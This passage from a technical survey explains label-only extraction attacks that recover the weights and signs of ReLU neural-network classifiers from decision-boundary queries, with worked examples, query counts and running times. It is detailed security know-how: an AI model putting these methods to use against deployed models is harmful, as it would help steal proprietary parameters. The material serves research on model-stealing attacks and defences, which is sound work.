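| 784-2-1, five MNIST pairs | Trained | 1,573 | 1.3 million | 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3072-2-1, five CIFAR-10 pairs | Trained | 6,149 | 5 million | 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Every attack finished within several hours on a single processor core. At these precisions, the copies of the random networks gave the same labels as the originals on all one million random inputs.

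With only two hidden neurons, the trained networks were weak classifiers. Their accuracy ranged from 85% to 95% on the digit pairs and from 69% to 84% on the CIFAR-10 pairs, where guessing gets 50%. The attack also recovered their weights less precisely than those of most of the random networks. Chen and colleagues found no clear rule linking the recovery error to the precision of the bisection or the shape of the boundary.

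Small parameter errors can add up when a network has many inputs. With a bisection precision of 10⁻¹⁴, the largest error in any parameter of the 25120-4-1 network was about 0.00004, but the guaranteed bound on the error in the logit was 0.13. The copy disagreed with the original on 0.02% of random inputs. Tightening the bisection precision to 10⁻¹⁶ removed these disagreements and lowered the bound to about 0.0001.

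This slow attack can handle a network with 100,489 parameters because nearly all of them are first-layer weights, and there is one of these per input for each neuron. Four neurons with 25,120 inputs have 100,480 weights between them, and the other nine parameters are five biases and four outgoing weights. Extra inputs add little work because they only add bisections to each normal. For 2048-4-1, the attack starts from 128 pairs and needs about 2,048 bisections for each, at 40 queries per bisection for a precision of 10⁻¹². That makes 10.5 million queries, almost exactly the number Chen and colleagues report at that precision.

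Adding neurons quickly makes the attack infeasible. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used scores to extract a network with almost the same number of parameters, but with 784 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. By the formula above, the 2024 attack would need about 2^16,520 steps to extract that network.

### Checking the reported limits

According to Carlini and colleagues, the 2024 attack handles only two classes, works only for a restricted set of architectures, and had succeeded only on networks with up to four neurons in at most two hidden layers. The 2024 paper confirms the first limit, since its method assumes a single logit, an assumption Chen and colleagues call fundamental. The third limit accurately describes the experiments, but the algorithm has no maximum number of neurons. Chen and colleagues kept the number small because of the running time.

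The 2024 attack works only on networks whose layer widths meet certain conditions. Chen and colleagues require at least as many inputs as there are neurons in any hidden layer, because otherwise the equations for the next layer have too many unknowns. In fact, with one boundary point per neuron, no hidden layer can be wider than any layer before it, because a narrow layer discards directions that can't be recovered from later normals. Carlini and colleagues describe a different restriction, writing that the attack runs in polynomial time only for a very limited number of hidden layers. In the 2024 analysis, depth hardly matters, since each extra hidden layer adds just one sign guess, and the running time is exponential in the number of neurons even with a single hidden layer.

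Carlini and colleagues also credit the attack with a polynomial number of queries, which contradicts the 2024 paper. Its appendix gives a number proportional to

d₀ × 2ⁿ × log₂(1/ε),

because the attacker has to collect enough random boundary points to hit every required pattern. With 256 hidden neurons, that means starting from about 2²⁵⁹ pairs. Their estimate that the attack would take 2²⁵⁶ time on the 832-neuron CIFAR-10 network is therefore far too low. The 2024 formula gives about 2^693,000, and that ignores the fact that the network has ten classes.

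### Hiding the scores as a defence

Before 2024, every practical query attack on ReLU neurons relied on changes in slope, which gave good reason to think that hiding the scores would protect the weights. In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues say that five earlier papers called label-only output a strong defence.

At least two of those papers were more cautious. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov listed this defence among several promising approaches, along with adding noise and detecting attacks, and wrote that any of them would easily break "our presented attack", which is a claim about one method. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* calls returning less information the most obvious defence, but shows that attacks with labels alone still succeed, though they need many more queries. Its evidence for exact recovery is limited to linear models. For neural networks,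 it reports approximate copies, each trained on about 108,000 labelled queries, that agreed with the originals on 99.2% of test inputs and 98.2% of uniformly random ones.

So hiding the scores had never prevented an attacker from making a good imitation. It did seem to prevent attackers from recovering the weights of hidden neurons, but Chen and colleagues showed that it doesn't for some small ReLU networks. Their attack posed no threat to a network of useful size, however, because the search would take too long to finish.

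Much of that search goes into working out which neurons are on at each facet. The bends between facets, where a single neuron switches on or off, give information about this, but the attack doesn't use them.

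## Recovering each neuron's weights up to a scale factor

The polynomial-time attack by Carlini and colleagues uses these bends to recover a neuron's weights. It combines dual spaces of that neuron, and the hard part is finding which dual points belong to the same neuron.

*Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) points out that a neuron can switch between on and off at a point on the decision boundary without bending the boundary, so not every switch is visible. This happens, for example, where all the later neurons it feeds are off.

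### Two lines in one plane

With three inputs, dual spaces are lines and the activation boundaries of first-layer neurons are planes, so the whole calculation can be done by hand. Take a network with three hidden neurons,

T = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃)

A = ReLU(x₁)

B = ReLU(x₂)

whose label is "yes" when T + 2A + B − 2 is positive and "no" otherwise. The attacker wants T's weights, (1, 2, −1).

The first dual point is s₁ = (0.5, 1, 2.5), where A and B are on and T switches. The attacker measures the boundary normals (2, 1, 0) and (3, 3, −1) on the two sides. Any movement that stays on both facets is perpendicular to both normals, so the cross product gives its direction:

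(2, 1, 0) × (3, 3, −1) = (−1, 2, 3)

The dual space is the line through s₁ in this direction. It lies in T's activation boundary, but also in infinitely many other planes.

The second dual point is s₂ = (1, −1, −1), where A is on, B is off and T switches. The normals there are (1, 0, 0) and (3, 2, −1), and their cross product is (0, 1, 2). T's activation boundary has to contain this direction as well. Two different directions in a plane fix its orientation, so the attacker takes one more cross product:

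(−1, 2, 3) × (0, 1, 2) = (1, 2, −1)

These are T's weights. Solving w·s₁ + b = 0 gives the bias b = 0, and s₂ gives the same value. Taking the cross product in the other order gives (−1, −2, 1), so the sign of the weights is still unknown. The calculation doesn't use the lengths of the measured normals, which can't be determined from labels.

The two lines meet at (1, 0, 1), where B switches. T's dual points form a broken line that bends there, and the bend gives the attacker the missing dimension. If both dual points had come from the same straight piece, the attacker would have measured the same line twice and still lacked that dimension.

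With d₀ inputs, a neuron's activation boundary has d₀ − 1 dimensions. Two different dual spaces of the neuron together span this boundary, and only one direction is perpendicular to it.

### Deciding which dual points belong together

In the example, we knew that both lines belonged to T, but an attacker has to test this. The attacker puts the directions of both dual spaces into a matrix as columns, adds the difference between the two dual points as one more column, and computes the rank, which is the number of linearly independent columns. The rank is at most d₀ − 1 if both dual spaces lie in one hyperplane, and d₀ otherwise.

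For T's two lines, the columns are (−1, 2, 3), (0, 1, 2) and s₁ − s₂ = (−0.5, 2, 3.5). The third column is the second plus half the first, so the rank is 2 and the lines pass.

Neuron A has a dual point at (0, 1, 1), with normals (1, 3, −1) and (3, 3, −1) and a dual line in the direction (0, 1, 3). Testing this line against T's second line gives the columns (0, 1, 2), (0, 1, 3) and (−1, 2, 2). These columns are linearly independent, so the rank is 3 and the attacker correctly concludes that the lines belong to different neurons.

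Carlini and colleagues use only the directions in their test, and Ito and colleagues add the difference between the points. The example needs this difference because, without it, the matrix would have only two columns, so its rank could never reach 3 and every pair would pass. With four or more inputs, the directions are usually enough, but they can't distinguish two neurons whose activation boundaries are parallel. Carlini and colleagues assume there are no such neurons.

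Measured directions contain small errors, so the matrix always has full rank, even for a correct pair. The attacker instead computes a singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks the matrix down into independent directions and gives the size of each, called a singular value. If the smallest singular value is close to zero, the columns almost fit into a hyperplane. Carlini and colleagues found that numerical errors make a wrong pair pass about once in a million tests. A million dual points form 500 billion pairs, so this error rate would produce about 500,000 wrong matches.

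To remove false matches, Carlini and colleagues draw a graph in which each dual point is a node and each passing pair is an edge, then look for groups in which every pair passes. A false match usually adds only one edge between a dual point and a group it doesn't belong to, so this step excludes it. They also test dual points three at a time and discard any three that don't fit into a common hyperplane. In their experiments, this removed all the false matches.

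Dual points from deeper layers are mixed in with those from the first layer. A deeper neuron's activation boundary bends in input space, so two of its dual points from different cells rarely lie on the same hyperplane. Most of these deeper-layer points therefore match no other point, and the attacker sets them aside for later.

### Working in the coordinates of a deeper layer

Suppose the attacker has recovered the first k − 1 layers, including the signs. The attacker can then compute hₖ₋₁ for any input and discard every dual point where a known neuron's input is zero. The remaining dual points belong to layer k or later.

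The attacker then translates each dual point into the coordinates of hₖ₋₁, where, as Ito and colleagues explain, the activation boundaries of layer k are flat. The point s becomes u = hₖ₋₁(s), and a direction δ in the dual space becomes Γₖ₋₁δ, where Γₖ₋₁ is the local linear map at s. If the columns of N₁ and N₂ are the directions of two dual spaces, with local linear maps Γ₁ and Γ₂, the pair passes when

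rank [Γ₁N₁, Γ₂N₂, u₁ − u₂] < ν.

In the first layer, ν is the number of inputs. In deeper layers, it is the number of neurons in layer k − 1 that are on at one or both of the points. A neuron that is off at both contributes a row of zeros, so the rank cannot reach the full width of the layer, regardless of which neurons caused the bends.

When two dual points have few active coordinates in common, they pass regardless of where they came from. On the coordinates active at one dual point, the weight vector must be a combination of the two boundary normals there, expressed in the coordinates of hₖ₋₁. Two dual points therefore leave four unknown coefficients. Each coordinate that is active at both points gives one equation, because the two combinations must agree on it, and the difference between the points gives one more. With two or fewer shared coordinates there are at most three equations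 for four unknowns, so some weight vector always fits. (This is also why the example with three inputs needs the difference. Without it, there are only three equations.)

In a layer of 256 neurons that are each on half the time, two points share about 64 active coordinates, and the problem rarely arises. In a layer of 16, they share about four, and if the neurons switch independently, about a fifth of pairs share two or fewer. Small networks therefore produce more false matches, although they are easier to attack in most other respects.

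Once the attacker has a group of m dual points from one neuron, all of them go into one matrix:

U = [Γ₁N₁, …, ΓₘNₘ, u₂ − u₁, …, uₘ − u₁]

If the matrix's rank is one less than the width of layer k − 1, only one direction w is perpendicular to every column. That direction is the neuron's weight vector up to a scale factor, and the bias on the same scale is −w·u₁. If the rank is lower, several weight vectors fit and the attacker needs more dual points. If the rank is higher, at least one dual point doesn't belong in the group, assuming exact arithmetic.

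Two dual points are rarely enough here, because at each one the attacker learns nothing about the weights on earlier neurons that are off. If half the earlier neurons are on at any dual point, each further point halves the number of unseen weights. In a layer of 256 neurons, eight dual points leave about one weight unseen, and 20 almost certainly leave none. Carlini and colleagues point out that the number of dual points needed grows with the logarithm of the width.

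That estimate assumes all neurons are on about equally often. Carlini and colleagues found some neurons in their trained network that were almost never on. If an earlier neuron is on at only one in 10,000 of the target neuron's dual points, the attacker needs about 10,000 dual points from that target neuron to see a single weight. A few such neurons raise the total number of dual points needed into the millions.

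### When a facet looks like a neuron

The rank test can also give a false match, even with exact arithmetic and many shared coordinates. For example, A's line and T's first line pass the test because the columns (−1, 2, 3), (0, 1, 3) and (0.5, 0, 1.5) have rank 2. But the cross product of the lines' directions, (3, 3, −1), isn't the weight vector of any neuron in the network. It is the normal of the boundary facet where all three neurons are on. Both lines are edges of that facet, so the plane they share is the facet's plane, not an activation boundary.

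Testing dual points three at a time doesn't catch this mistake. The facet is a triangle, and its third side is a dual line of B. All three lines lie in the plane of the facet, so every pair and the triple pass the test, even though the lines belong to three different neurons.

The attacker can detect the mistake from the measured normals, because (3, 3, −1) is one of the two normals at each of the three dual points. T's real weight vector, (1, 2, −1), isn't parallel to any normal at s₁ or s₂. In the first layer, the attacker can therefore look for pairs of dual points that share a normal.

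In deeper layers it is harder to see that two dual points lie on one flat piece of the decision boundary. Points on the same piece in the coordinates of hₖ₋₁ can have different normals in input space, because the local linear maps differ. Ito and colleagues solve this by translating the candidate w back to input space at every dual point in its group, which gives wΓₖ₋₁, and comparing it with the two normals measured there. At each point, they compute the absolute cosine of the angle between wΓₖ₋₁ and each normal, and take the larger value as the score. They reject the candidate if the score is at least 0.97 at more than 99% of the points. In the example, they reject (3, 3, −1) because it scores 1 at every point of its group. They keep T's weight vector, which scores 0.94 at s₁ and 0.87 at s₂.

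Attacks that use logits don't have this problem, because they find critical points away from the decision boundary. Ito and colleagues expect it to affect label-only attacks mainly in deeper layers, because the layers after those have few different on/off patterns, even across random inputs. Fewer patterns mean fewer and larger facets, so two dual points are more likely to lie on the same one.

### Neurons from the next layer

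An attacker can also mistake a neuron in layer k + 1 for one in layer k. For example, suppose the earlier toy network, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), also has a second-layer neuron C = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 3). In the upper right quadrant, C's activation boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 3. An attacker who has seen this boundary only in that quadrant would conclude that the first layer contains a neuron with weights (1, 1) and bias −3.

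The same thing happens in any layer. If layer k has the same on/off pattern at two dual points of a neuron in layer k + 1, that neuron's input is the same affine function of hₖ₋₁ at both points. Ito and colleagues call the resulting false candidates "noise components", a term from an earlier attack on logits.

They also show that one neuron of layer k may differ between the two points. Let z be the output of that neuron. Every dual point satisfies two equations, one for the activation boundary in layer k + 1 and one for the decision boundary:

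L₁ + pz = 0

L₂ + qz = 0

L₁ and L₂ are affine functions of hₖ₋₁, and p and q are constants. If the two points lie between the same pair of classes and all other neurons from layer k onwards are in the same state, both points have the same L₁, L₂, p and q. Multiplying the first equation by q and the second by p, then subtracting, eliminates z and gives qL₁ − pL₂ = 0. This equation holds whether the neuron is on or off, so the two dual spaces lie in one hyperplane that is neither an activation boundary nor a facet.

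The attacker can tell such candidates from real neurons by testing them elsewhere in the input space. In the toy network, the false line x₁ + x₂ = 3 continues into the lower right quadrant and passes through (4, −1), but no neuron switches there, because C's real boundary has turned to follow x₁ = 3. An attacker with access to logits can check whether an activation boundary bends in this way. With only labels, the attacker has to find a place where the candidate's hyperplane crosses the decision boundary in a new cell, and check whether the decision boundary bends there, as it should for a real neuron but usually doesn't for a false candidate.

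Ito and colleagues start this search from dual points that they did not use to compute the candidate. From a point x on a neighbouring facet, they move along the facet towards the candidate's hyperplane. If c(x) = w·hₖ₋₁(x) + b is the candidate's value at x, the distance to travel is

|c(x)| / ‖gradient of c along the facet‖,

provided that no neuron switches on the way. They try the shortest distances first to reduce that risk.

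In tests with 20,000 dual points from each of two trained networks with six hidden layers of 16 neurons, they found both kinds of false group among those that passed the rank test. Carlini and colleagues reported no false matches left after their check of triples, but such a check removes only chance errors, and the dual points in a false group of either kind all lie in one hyperplane. False groups were probably rarer in Carlini and colleagues' network because its layers were much wider.

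### Weights that rarely or never show

Even a correct group can leave some of a neuron's weights unknown. Consider a second-layer neuron

ReLU(h₁ + 5h₂ − 1), with h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2).

The target neuron's activation boundary is x₁ = 1, where h₂ is zero, so the weight 5 has no effect on any dual point the attacker collects there. But the weight matters when x₁ is greater than 2, because h₂ and the target neuron are then both on, and a copy with the wrong weight would compute the wrong output.

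Ito and colleagues call such a weight unreachable. A weight is query-intensive if the earlier neuron is on at some points of the target's activation boundary, but at so few that random search needs a great many queries to find one. If the two neurons can never be on together, the weight has no effect on the network and the attacker can ignore it.

For query-intensive weights, Ito and colleagues replace the random search with a directed one. They start at a known dual point of the target neuron, where the earlier neuron is off. They then move in the direction that raises the earlier neuron's input fastest while staying on both the decision boundary and the target's activation boundary. They can compute this direction because they know all the earlier layers, and they update it whenever a known neuron switches on or off. When the earlier neuron's input reaches zero, they take a small step further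 to turn it on and look for a new dual point nearby.

The search can fail if an unknown neuron in a later layer switches on the way, because the decision boundary then turns and the attacker's direction is no longer valid. Ito and colleagues then restart from another dual point, trying up to 16 starting points.

Searching on the target's own boundary cannot find an unreachable weight. Ito and colleagues recover these weights from the activation boundaries of the next layer using cross-layer extraction, a technique they first developed for persistent neurons.

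With these additions, they recovered the signatures of all neurons in four trained networks of width 16, except those that were on for at most 1% of random inputs. After scaling to length one, each recovered weight vector differed from the true one by at most 0.00001. The additional searches and checks added less than 0.2% to the queries already used to collect dual points. Computing the signatures took between 25 seconds and just over an hour per network.

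### The cost of comparing every pair

For large networks, grouping the dual points takes far more computing time than solving for the weights. Comparing every pair of n dual points takes about n²/2 rank tests. Each test computes the SVD of a matrix with d rows and about 2d columns, where d is the number of inputs to the layer. This takes on the order of d³ operations, so the total grows as n²d³.

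Carlini and colleagues left this step out of the running time of their CIFAR-10 experiment. They estimated that the naive method would take weeks for a million dual points. Later measurements in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, by Zirui Chen and colleagues, suggest that this estimate is about right for narrow layers and far too low for wide ones. With 64 coordinates, one test took about 2 milliseconds, so 500 billion tests would take 32 years on their machine, or roughly six weeks if a 256-core server could run 256 tests at a time. With the 3,072 coordinates of the CIFAR-10 network's first layer, one test took 2.3 seconds.

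Zirui Chen and colleagues propose two faster tests, both of which use the boundary normals directly and need no further queries. A normal m in input space and the corresponding normal G in the coordinates of hₖ₋₁ are related by

m = GΓₖ₋₁,

so the attacker can solve for G, up to length, on the active coordinates. This takes on the order of d³ operations, but only once per dual point instead of once per pair.

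The first method, Normal Rank Check, relies on the target's weight vector being a combination of the two normals at each of its dual points. In the worked example, T's weights are (3, 3, −1) − (2, 1, 0) at s₁ and (3, 2, −1) − 2 × (1, 0, 0) at s₂. If two dual points belong to the same neuron, the planes spanned by their pairs of normals must therefore share a direction. The attacker puts the four normals into a matrix and checks whether its rank is less than 4. The condition is the same as in the original test with directions only, but the matrix has four rows instead of about 2d.

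The check leaves out the difference between the points, so it needs at least four shared active coordinates, and Zirui Chen and colleagues exclude pairs with fewer. They tested the method on 10,000 dual points from the CIFAR-10 network. In every layer, at least 99.95% of the pairs it matched were correct. It found all the true pairs in the first two layers, 99.4% in the third and 88.6% in the fourth. The drop in the fourth layer comes from dual points where the local linear map has lost some directions, so m no longer fully determines G.

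The second method, Approximate Signature Vector, estimates each neuron's weight vector from a single dual point. Let n_on and n_off be the two normals in the coordinates of hₖ₋₁, scaled to length one. The estimate is the part of one normal that is perpendicular to the other:

v = n_on − (n_on·n_off) n_off

The normal on the active side is n_off plus a multiple of w, so v points in the direction of w minus its component along n_off. The estimate is good if w is almost perpendicular to n_off. The abstract of the June 2026 version of *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* gives two reasons to expect this: random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and trained neurons tend to learn different features.

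For random weights, one minus the cosine of the angle between v and w is at most 1/d on average. With 256 coordinates, the angle is typically about 4 degrees. The estimate is useless in the three-dimensional example, where the one for T at s₁ is (−0.6, 1.2, −1), which is 47 degrees off.

The attacker doesn't know which side of the bend is active, so they compute the estimate both ways. To compare two dual points, the attacker checks all four pairings of their estimates and keeps the best match. Each comparison takes only a few inner products. The method also largely avoids confusing facets with neurons in wide layers, because two dual points on the same facet share a normal but have different estimates if they belong to different neurons.

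It needs more shared coordinates than Normal Rank Check. In the third layer of the CIFAR-10 network, only 20% of its matches were correct for pairs with fewer than ten shared coordinates, compared with 99% for pairs with ten or more. Zirui Chen and colleagues therefore use only pairs with at least ten, which discards about 9% of the dual points in the third layer and 21% in the fourth. On a network with hidden layers of 64 neurons, the estimates were less accurate, and the team used Normal Rank Check for the second and third layers.

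The table compares the running times. The first two rows cover grouping alone, and the others cover the whole signature recovery for one layer.

| Task | Original test | Normal Rank Check | Approximate Signature Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, layer 1, 200 dual points | 11.8 hours | 3.6 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 network, layer 1, 2,000 dual points | 847 hours (estimate) | 4.4 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
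| 64-neuron layers, layer 1, about 3,000 dual points | 55 minutes | – | 3 minutes |
| 64-neuron layers, layer 2, about 300,000 dual points | 1,479 hours (estimate) | 4.2 hours | – |
| CIFAR-10 network, layer 1, 100,000 dual points | 94 years (estimate) | – | 6.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 network, layer 2, 100,000 dual points | 11 years (estimate) | – | 4.2 hours |

Only two of the speedups are based on measured times for both methods. On 200 dual points, the new methods were about 12,000 and 59,000 times as fast as the original test. On the first layer of the smaller network, the whole recovery was about 18 times as fast. The other times for the original test are estimates, calculated by multiplying the time for one comparison by the number of comparisons. These estimates, one of which is 94 years, are plausible for a direct implementation, but an attacker would surely have optimised the code first.

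Zirui Chen and colleagues also give an average number of comparisons that grows only in proportion to n. They pick one dual point, compare it with all the others, remove everything that matches and repeat. If the dual points are spread evenly over the layer's neurons, the pool shrinks steadily and this takes about n/2 comparisons per neuron on average, or 12.8 million in all for 100,000 dual points and 256 neurons. Chen and colleagues count 1.3 billion comparisons for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, about 100 times as many, probably because nearly two thirds of the dual points in that network belong to deeper layers. Most of those points match nothing, so they stay in the pool and the attacker keeps comparing them with new points. The number of comparisons therefore still grows roughly with n², and the practical gain comes from each comparison taking thousands of times less computation.

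In these experiments, Zirui Chen and colleagues started each layer of a fully connected network from the true parameters of the layers before it, because the 2024 sign test got some signs wrong in the deeper layers when they ran it on the smaller network. For the CIFAR-10 network, they also used the known weights to find the dual points.

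## Finding the active side of each neuron

After signature recovery, the sign of each neuron in the layer is still unknown. In the three-input example, T's weights are either (1, 2, −1) or (−1, −2, 1).

A wrong sign changes the neuron's output by its input z, and rescaling can't correct this. Since z is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, the next layer could cancel the change only if other neurons in the neuron's own layer passed on that function without ever switching off, which ordinary neurons don't do.

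A sign error carries over into the next layer's coordinates, where a neuron's dual points no longer lie on a common hyperplane. Tang and colleagues use this as a check. If the attacker can't recover the next layer's signatures, at least one sign is probably wrong. The check doesn't show which one, so with k doubtful neurons the attacker may have to try 2ᵏ combinations of signs. A useful sign test therefore has to be right about every neuron, or at least give its wrong answers low confidence.

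### Boundary walking

Carlini and colleagues look for the side on which later neurons switch sooner. The attacker starts at a dual point of the target neuron and walks along the decision boundary, away from the target's activation boundary, until a neuron in a later layer causes a bend. The attacker then does the same on the other side, and the side with the shorter distance gets one vote as the active side.

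Later neurons should change about 1.4 times as fast on the target neuron's active side as on its inactive side. Suppose a small step changes the target's input by ε. In a layer of n neurons, the same step changes the input of each other neuron by about ε/√n, because their weights point in mostly unrelated directions. Together, the other neurons contribute a change of length about ε. On the inactive side, the target's output stays at zero, so the total length is still about ε. On the active side, the target adds its own ε, which brings the total to about √2·ε. Carlini and colleagues measured an average ratio of about 1.2 between the two sides in their CIFAR-10 network. At that ratio, a later neuron's input that has to rise by 6 might do so after 5 units of distance on the active side and 6 on the inactive side.

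The step that changes the target's input fastest points along v = wΓₖ₋₁, which is perpendicular to the target's activation boundary. But the attacker has to stay on the decision boundary to notice any bends, so they remove the part of v that leads off it. If m is the boundary normal scaled to length one, the walking direction is

v − (v·m)m.

The attacker can't use every bend in the decision boundary. Some come from neurons in earlier layers or other neurons in the same layer, and when these occur has nothing to do with whether the target is on. The attacker can recognise them by checking whether any known neuron has an input of zero there, which doesn't require the current layer's signs. The attacker can then discard the dual point, or measure the normal of the new facet, work out a new direction and keep walking, adding up the distances along all the facets. Carlini and colleagues keep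 walking, but give up on a dual point if they keep running into the same earlier neurons.

In the last hidden layer, the walk needs a different stopping point because there are no later neurons. The attacker instead walks along the decision boundary until it meets the boundary of a third class.

In the first layer, the attacker can often do much better. With 3,072 inputs and 256 neurons, there are directions that change the target neuron's input without changing the input of any other neuron in the layer. On the inactive side, a step in such a direction doesn't change the layer's output, so no later neuron can switch. Carlini and colleagues call this perfect control and report that every vote in their first layer was right.

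According to Ito and colleagues, an updated version of the 2024 paper demonstrates boundary walking with labels alone on a small artificial network with orthogonal weights. The attacker looks for dual points at which all earlier neurons are on. On the inactive side, a walk from such a point cannot switch any later neuron until it has switched an earlier one, so a single walk can determine the sign, but such points are rare in trained networks.

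### How many votes it takes

Later neurons usually change faster on the active side. In white-box measurements, Carlini and colleagues found this in 96% of comparisons for the average neuron in the second hidden layer and 82% in the third. But when Tang and colleagues tested ten neurons per layer on a network with the same layer widths, using 1,000 dual points per neuron, only 53% to 57% of the votes were right.

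A rough model explains the gap. The two walks go in opposite directions, so a later neuron whose input approaches zero on one side usually moves away from zero on the other. The walks therefore tend to end at different neurons, and one of these may simply have been closer to switching at the start. If bends occur at random along each walk, at a rate proportional to the speed, the active side wins with probability

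1.2 / (1.2 + 1) ≈ 55%.

To get a reliable answer from such weak votes, the attacker takes a majority over many dual points. Suppose each vote is right with probability ½ + δ, independently of the others. The majority of N votes can be wrong only if the share of right votes falls short of its expected value by at least δ. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this to

exp(−2δ²N).

Setting this equal to an acceptable error probability α and solving for N gives

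N ≥ ln(1/α) / (2δ²).

For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and ln(1/α) is about 4.6. If 55% of single votes are right, δ is 0.05 and the attacker needs about 920 votes. At 65% the attacker needs about 100 votes, and at 53% about 2,560.

These numbers are conservative for a single neuron, since a normal approximation gives about 540 votes instead of 920. But the attacker needs every sign in the layer, and with 256 neurons at 99% confidence each, two or three signs could still be wrong. The inequality guarantees 99% confidence for the whole layer with about 2,030 votes per neuron.

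Carlini and colleagues collected at least 100 votes per neuron in the first and last hidden layers and at least 1,000 in the two layers between them. Six neurons in the second layer and seven in the third stayed below 75% confidence, so the team reran them on new dual points. Rerunning neurons this way is sensible in practice, but it weakens the statistical guarantee, which assumes that the attacker fixes the number of votes in advance.

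More votes help only if each vote is more likely to pick the neuron's active side than its inactive side. In the first layer, Tang and colleagues found that 54% of votes were right on average, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points between neurons. With nearly 1,000 votes per neuron, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points. So for some neurons, the wrong side probably won most of the votes, and more votes would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

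That 54% is also hard to reconcile with the perfect votes that Carlini and colleagues report for the first layer of a network with the same widths. The walking direction most likely explains the difference. Tang and colleagues describe the direction perpendicular to the activation boundary, projected onto the facet, and moving in that direction also changes other neurons in the layer.

Walking takes more queries in deeper layers. In the same test, the average number of bends from known layers rose from 0.9 per dual point in the first layer to 12.5 in the fourth, and the share of dual points that produced a vote fell from 99.7% to 3.2%. The test used normals taken from the known network. An attacker with only labels would have to measure a new normal after each of these bends, which takes about 154,000 queries. In the fourth layer, that comes to about 60 million queries per usable vote.

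### An exact method for layers that narrow

Canales-Martínez and Santos (2025), in *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, replace the votes with a system of linear equations. On any facet, the boundary normal is a weighted sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on. If ŵⱼ is the signature of neuron j in the target layer, then

m = c₁ŵ₁Γₖ₋₁ + c₂ŵ₂Γₖ₋₁ + …,

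where cⱼ is zero for every neuron that is off. The attacker knows m up to length, as well as all the signatures and the local linear map, and solves for the coefficients up to a common factor. The unknown signs do no harm, because reversing a signature only reverses its coefficient. (Tang and colleagues set out the system with one equation for each small displacement along the facet, but the unknowns are the same.)

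At the point (1, −0.1) in the two-neuron toy network, the measured normal is (1, 0). The signatures are (1, 0) and (0, 1) up to sign, so the coefficients are 1 and 0, and the second neuron must be off. If the attacker has (0, 1) for that neuron, its input at this point is −0.1, which is consistent with the neuron being off. If the attacker has (0, −1), the input would be +0.1 and the neuron would be on, so the attacker reverses the signature. The first neuron has a nonzero coefficient, so its input must be positive, and a single facet therefore determines both signs.

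This works only if the equations have a unique solution. A layer of n neurons has n unknown coefficients, so the attacker needs n independent directions of movement at the input to that layer. Movement has to pass through the earlier layers, and the number of independent directions can't exceed the number of neurons that are on in any of them. So no layer can be wider than any layer before it. In practice, the earlier layers must be about twice as wide, because around half their neurons are off. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network is easy, with 256 unknowns and 3,072 inputs. For the second layer, only about 128 of the 256 first-layer neurons are on at any point, so there are about half as many independent equations as unknowns.

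The method also assumes that every active neuron affects the logits. If all the later neurons that an active neuron feeds are off, its coefficient is zero and the attacker mistakes it for an inactive neuron.

### Comparing the two normals at a bend

Two methods from September 2026 need no walking. They reuse the two normals that the attacker has already measured at each dual point to recover the signatures. Both methods rely on the fact that these normals differ by a multiple of the target's weights. In the coordinates of hₖ₋₁,

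G_on = G_off + g·w.

The attacker knows w up to sign, and both normals up to length, but not which normal is G_on.

In deeper layers, the attacker can often recover only the part of each normal that lies in the directions the earlier layers let through. These directions span the visible space, whose dimension is r in the formulas below. To make the comparison fair, the attacker also drops the part of w outside this space.

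#### Normal Alignment

Tang and colleagues compare the lengths of the two normals. Scale w to length one and split the inactive-side normal into a part along w and a part p perpendicular to it:

G_off = a·w + p

G_on = (a + g)·w + p

The squared lengths of the inactive-side and active-side normals are a² + |p|² and (a + g)² + |p|², so the active side's is larger by 2ag + g². If g is positive as often as negative, regardless of a, then 2ag averages to zero. Since g² is always positive, the active-side normal is longer on average.

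Labels don't reveal the lengths, but they do reveal the angles. The squared cosine of the angle between w and G_off is

a² / (a² + |p|²),

and for G_on the same formula holds with a + g in place of a. Since p is the same on both sides, the longer normal is always the one more closely aligned with w, in either direction. The attacker therefore compares the absolute cosines and gives one vote to the side with the larger one.

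At T's first dual point, s₁, the normals are (2, 1, 0) and (3, 3, −1). Their cosines with (1, 2, −1) are 0.73 and 0.94, so the vote goes to the second side, where T is on. At s₂, the cosines are 0.41 and 0.87, and the vote is right again. But if T had an outgoing weight of −1 instead of 1, the active-side normal at s₁ would be (2, 1, 0) − (1, 2, −1) = (1, −1, 1). Its absolute cosine is 0.47, so the vote would go to the wrong side. This happens whenever g opposes a and is less than twice as large.

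How often are the votes right? If the factors g are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and equal variance, as in a randomly initialised network, Tang and colleagues prove that the probability is

½ + (1/π)·arcsin(1/√(1 + 4τ)).

Here τ is the sum of the squared inner products between w and the weight vectors of the other active neurons, with w scaled to length one in the visible space. If all the weight vectors are perpendicular, τ is zero and every vote is right. For random vectors of equal length, each squared inner product averages 1/r, so if about r neurons are active, τ is about 1 and the formula gives 65%. This result does not depend on the width of the layer, so wide layers should be no harder than narrow ones.

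The team tested 12 hidden layers in four trained CIFAR-10 networks, with widths from 32 to 256 and 200 dual points per neuron. On average, 70% of votes were right, slightly more than the 66% the formula predicted. The majority vote gave the right sign for 1,417 of 1,440 neurons. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 58 votes are enough for 99% confidence in a neuron's sign if 70% of its votes are right.

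#### The cosine method

Ito and colleagues start from the same cosines but compare how widely they vary. In a space of r dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions has mean zero and variance 1/r. That describes the angle between w and the inactive-side normal. On the active side, the extra g·w shifts the cosine up or down by a random amount. If q neurons contribute about equally to the normal, the square of this shift is typically about 1/q, so the variance rises to

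1/r + 1/q.

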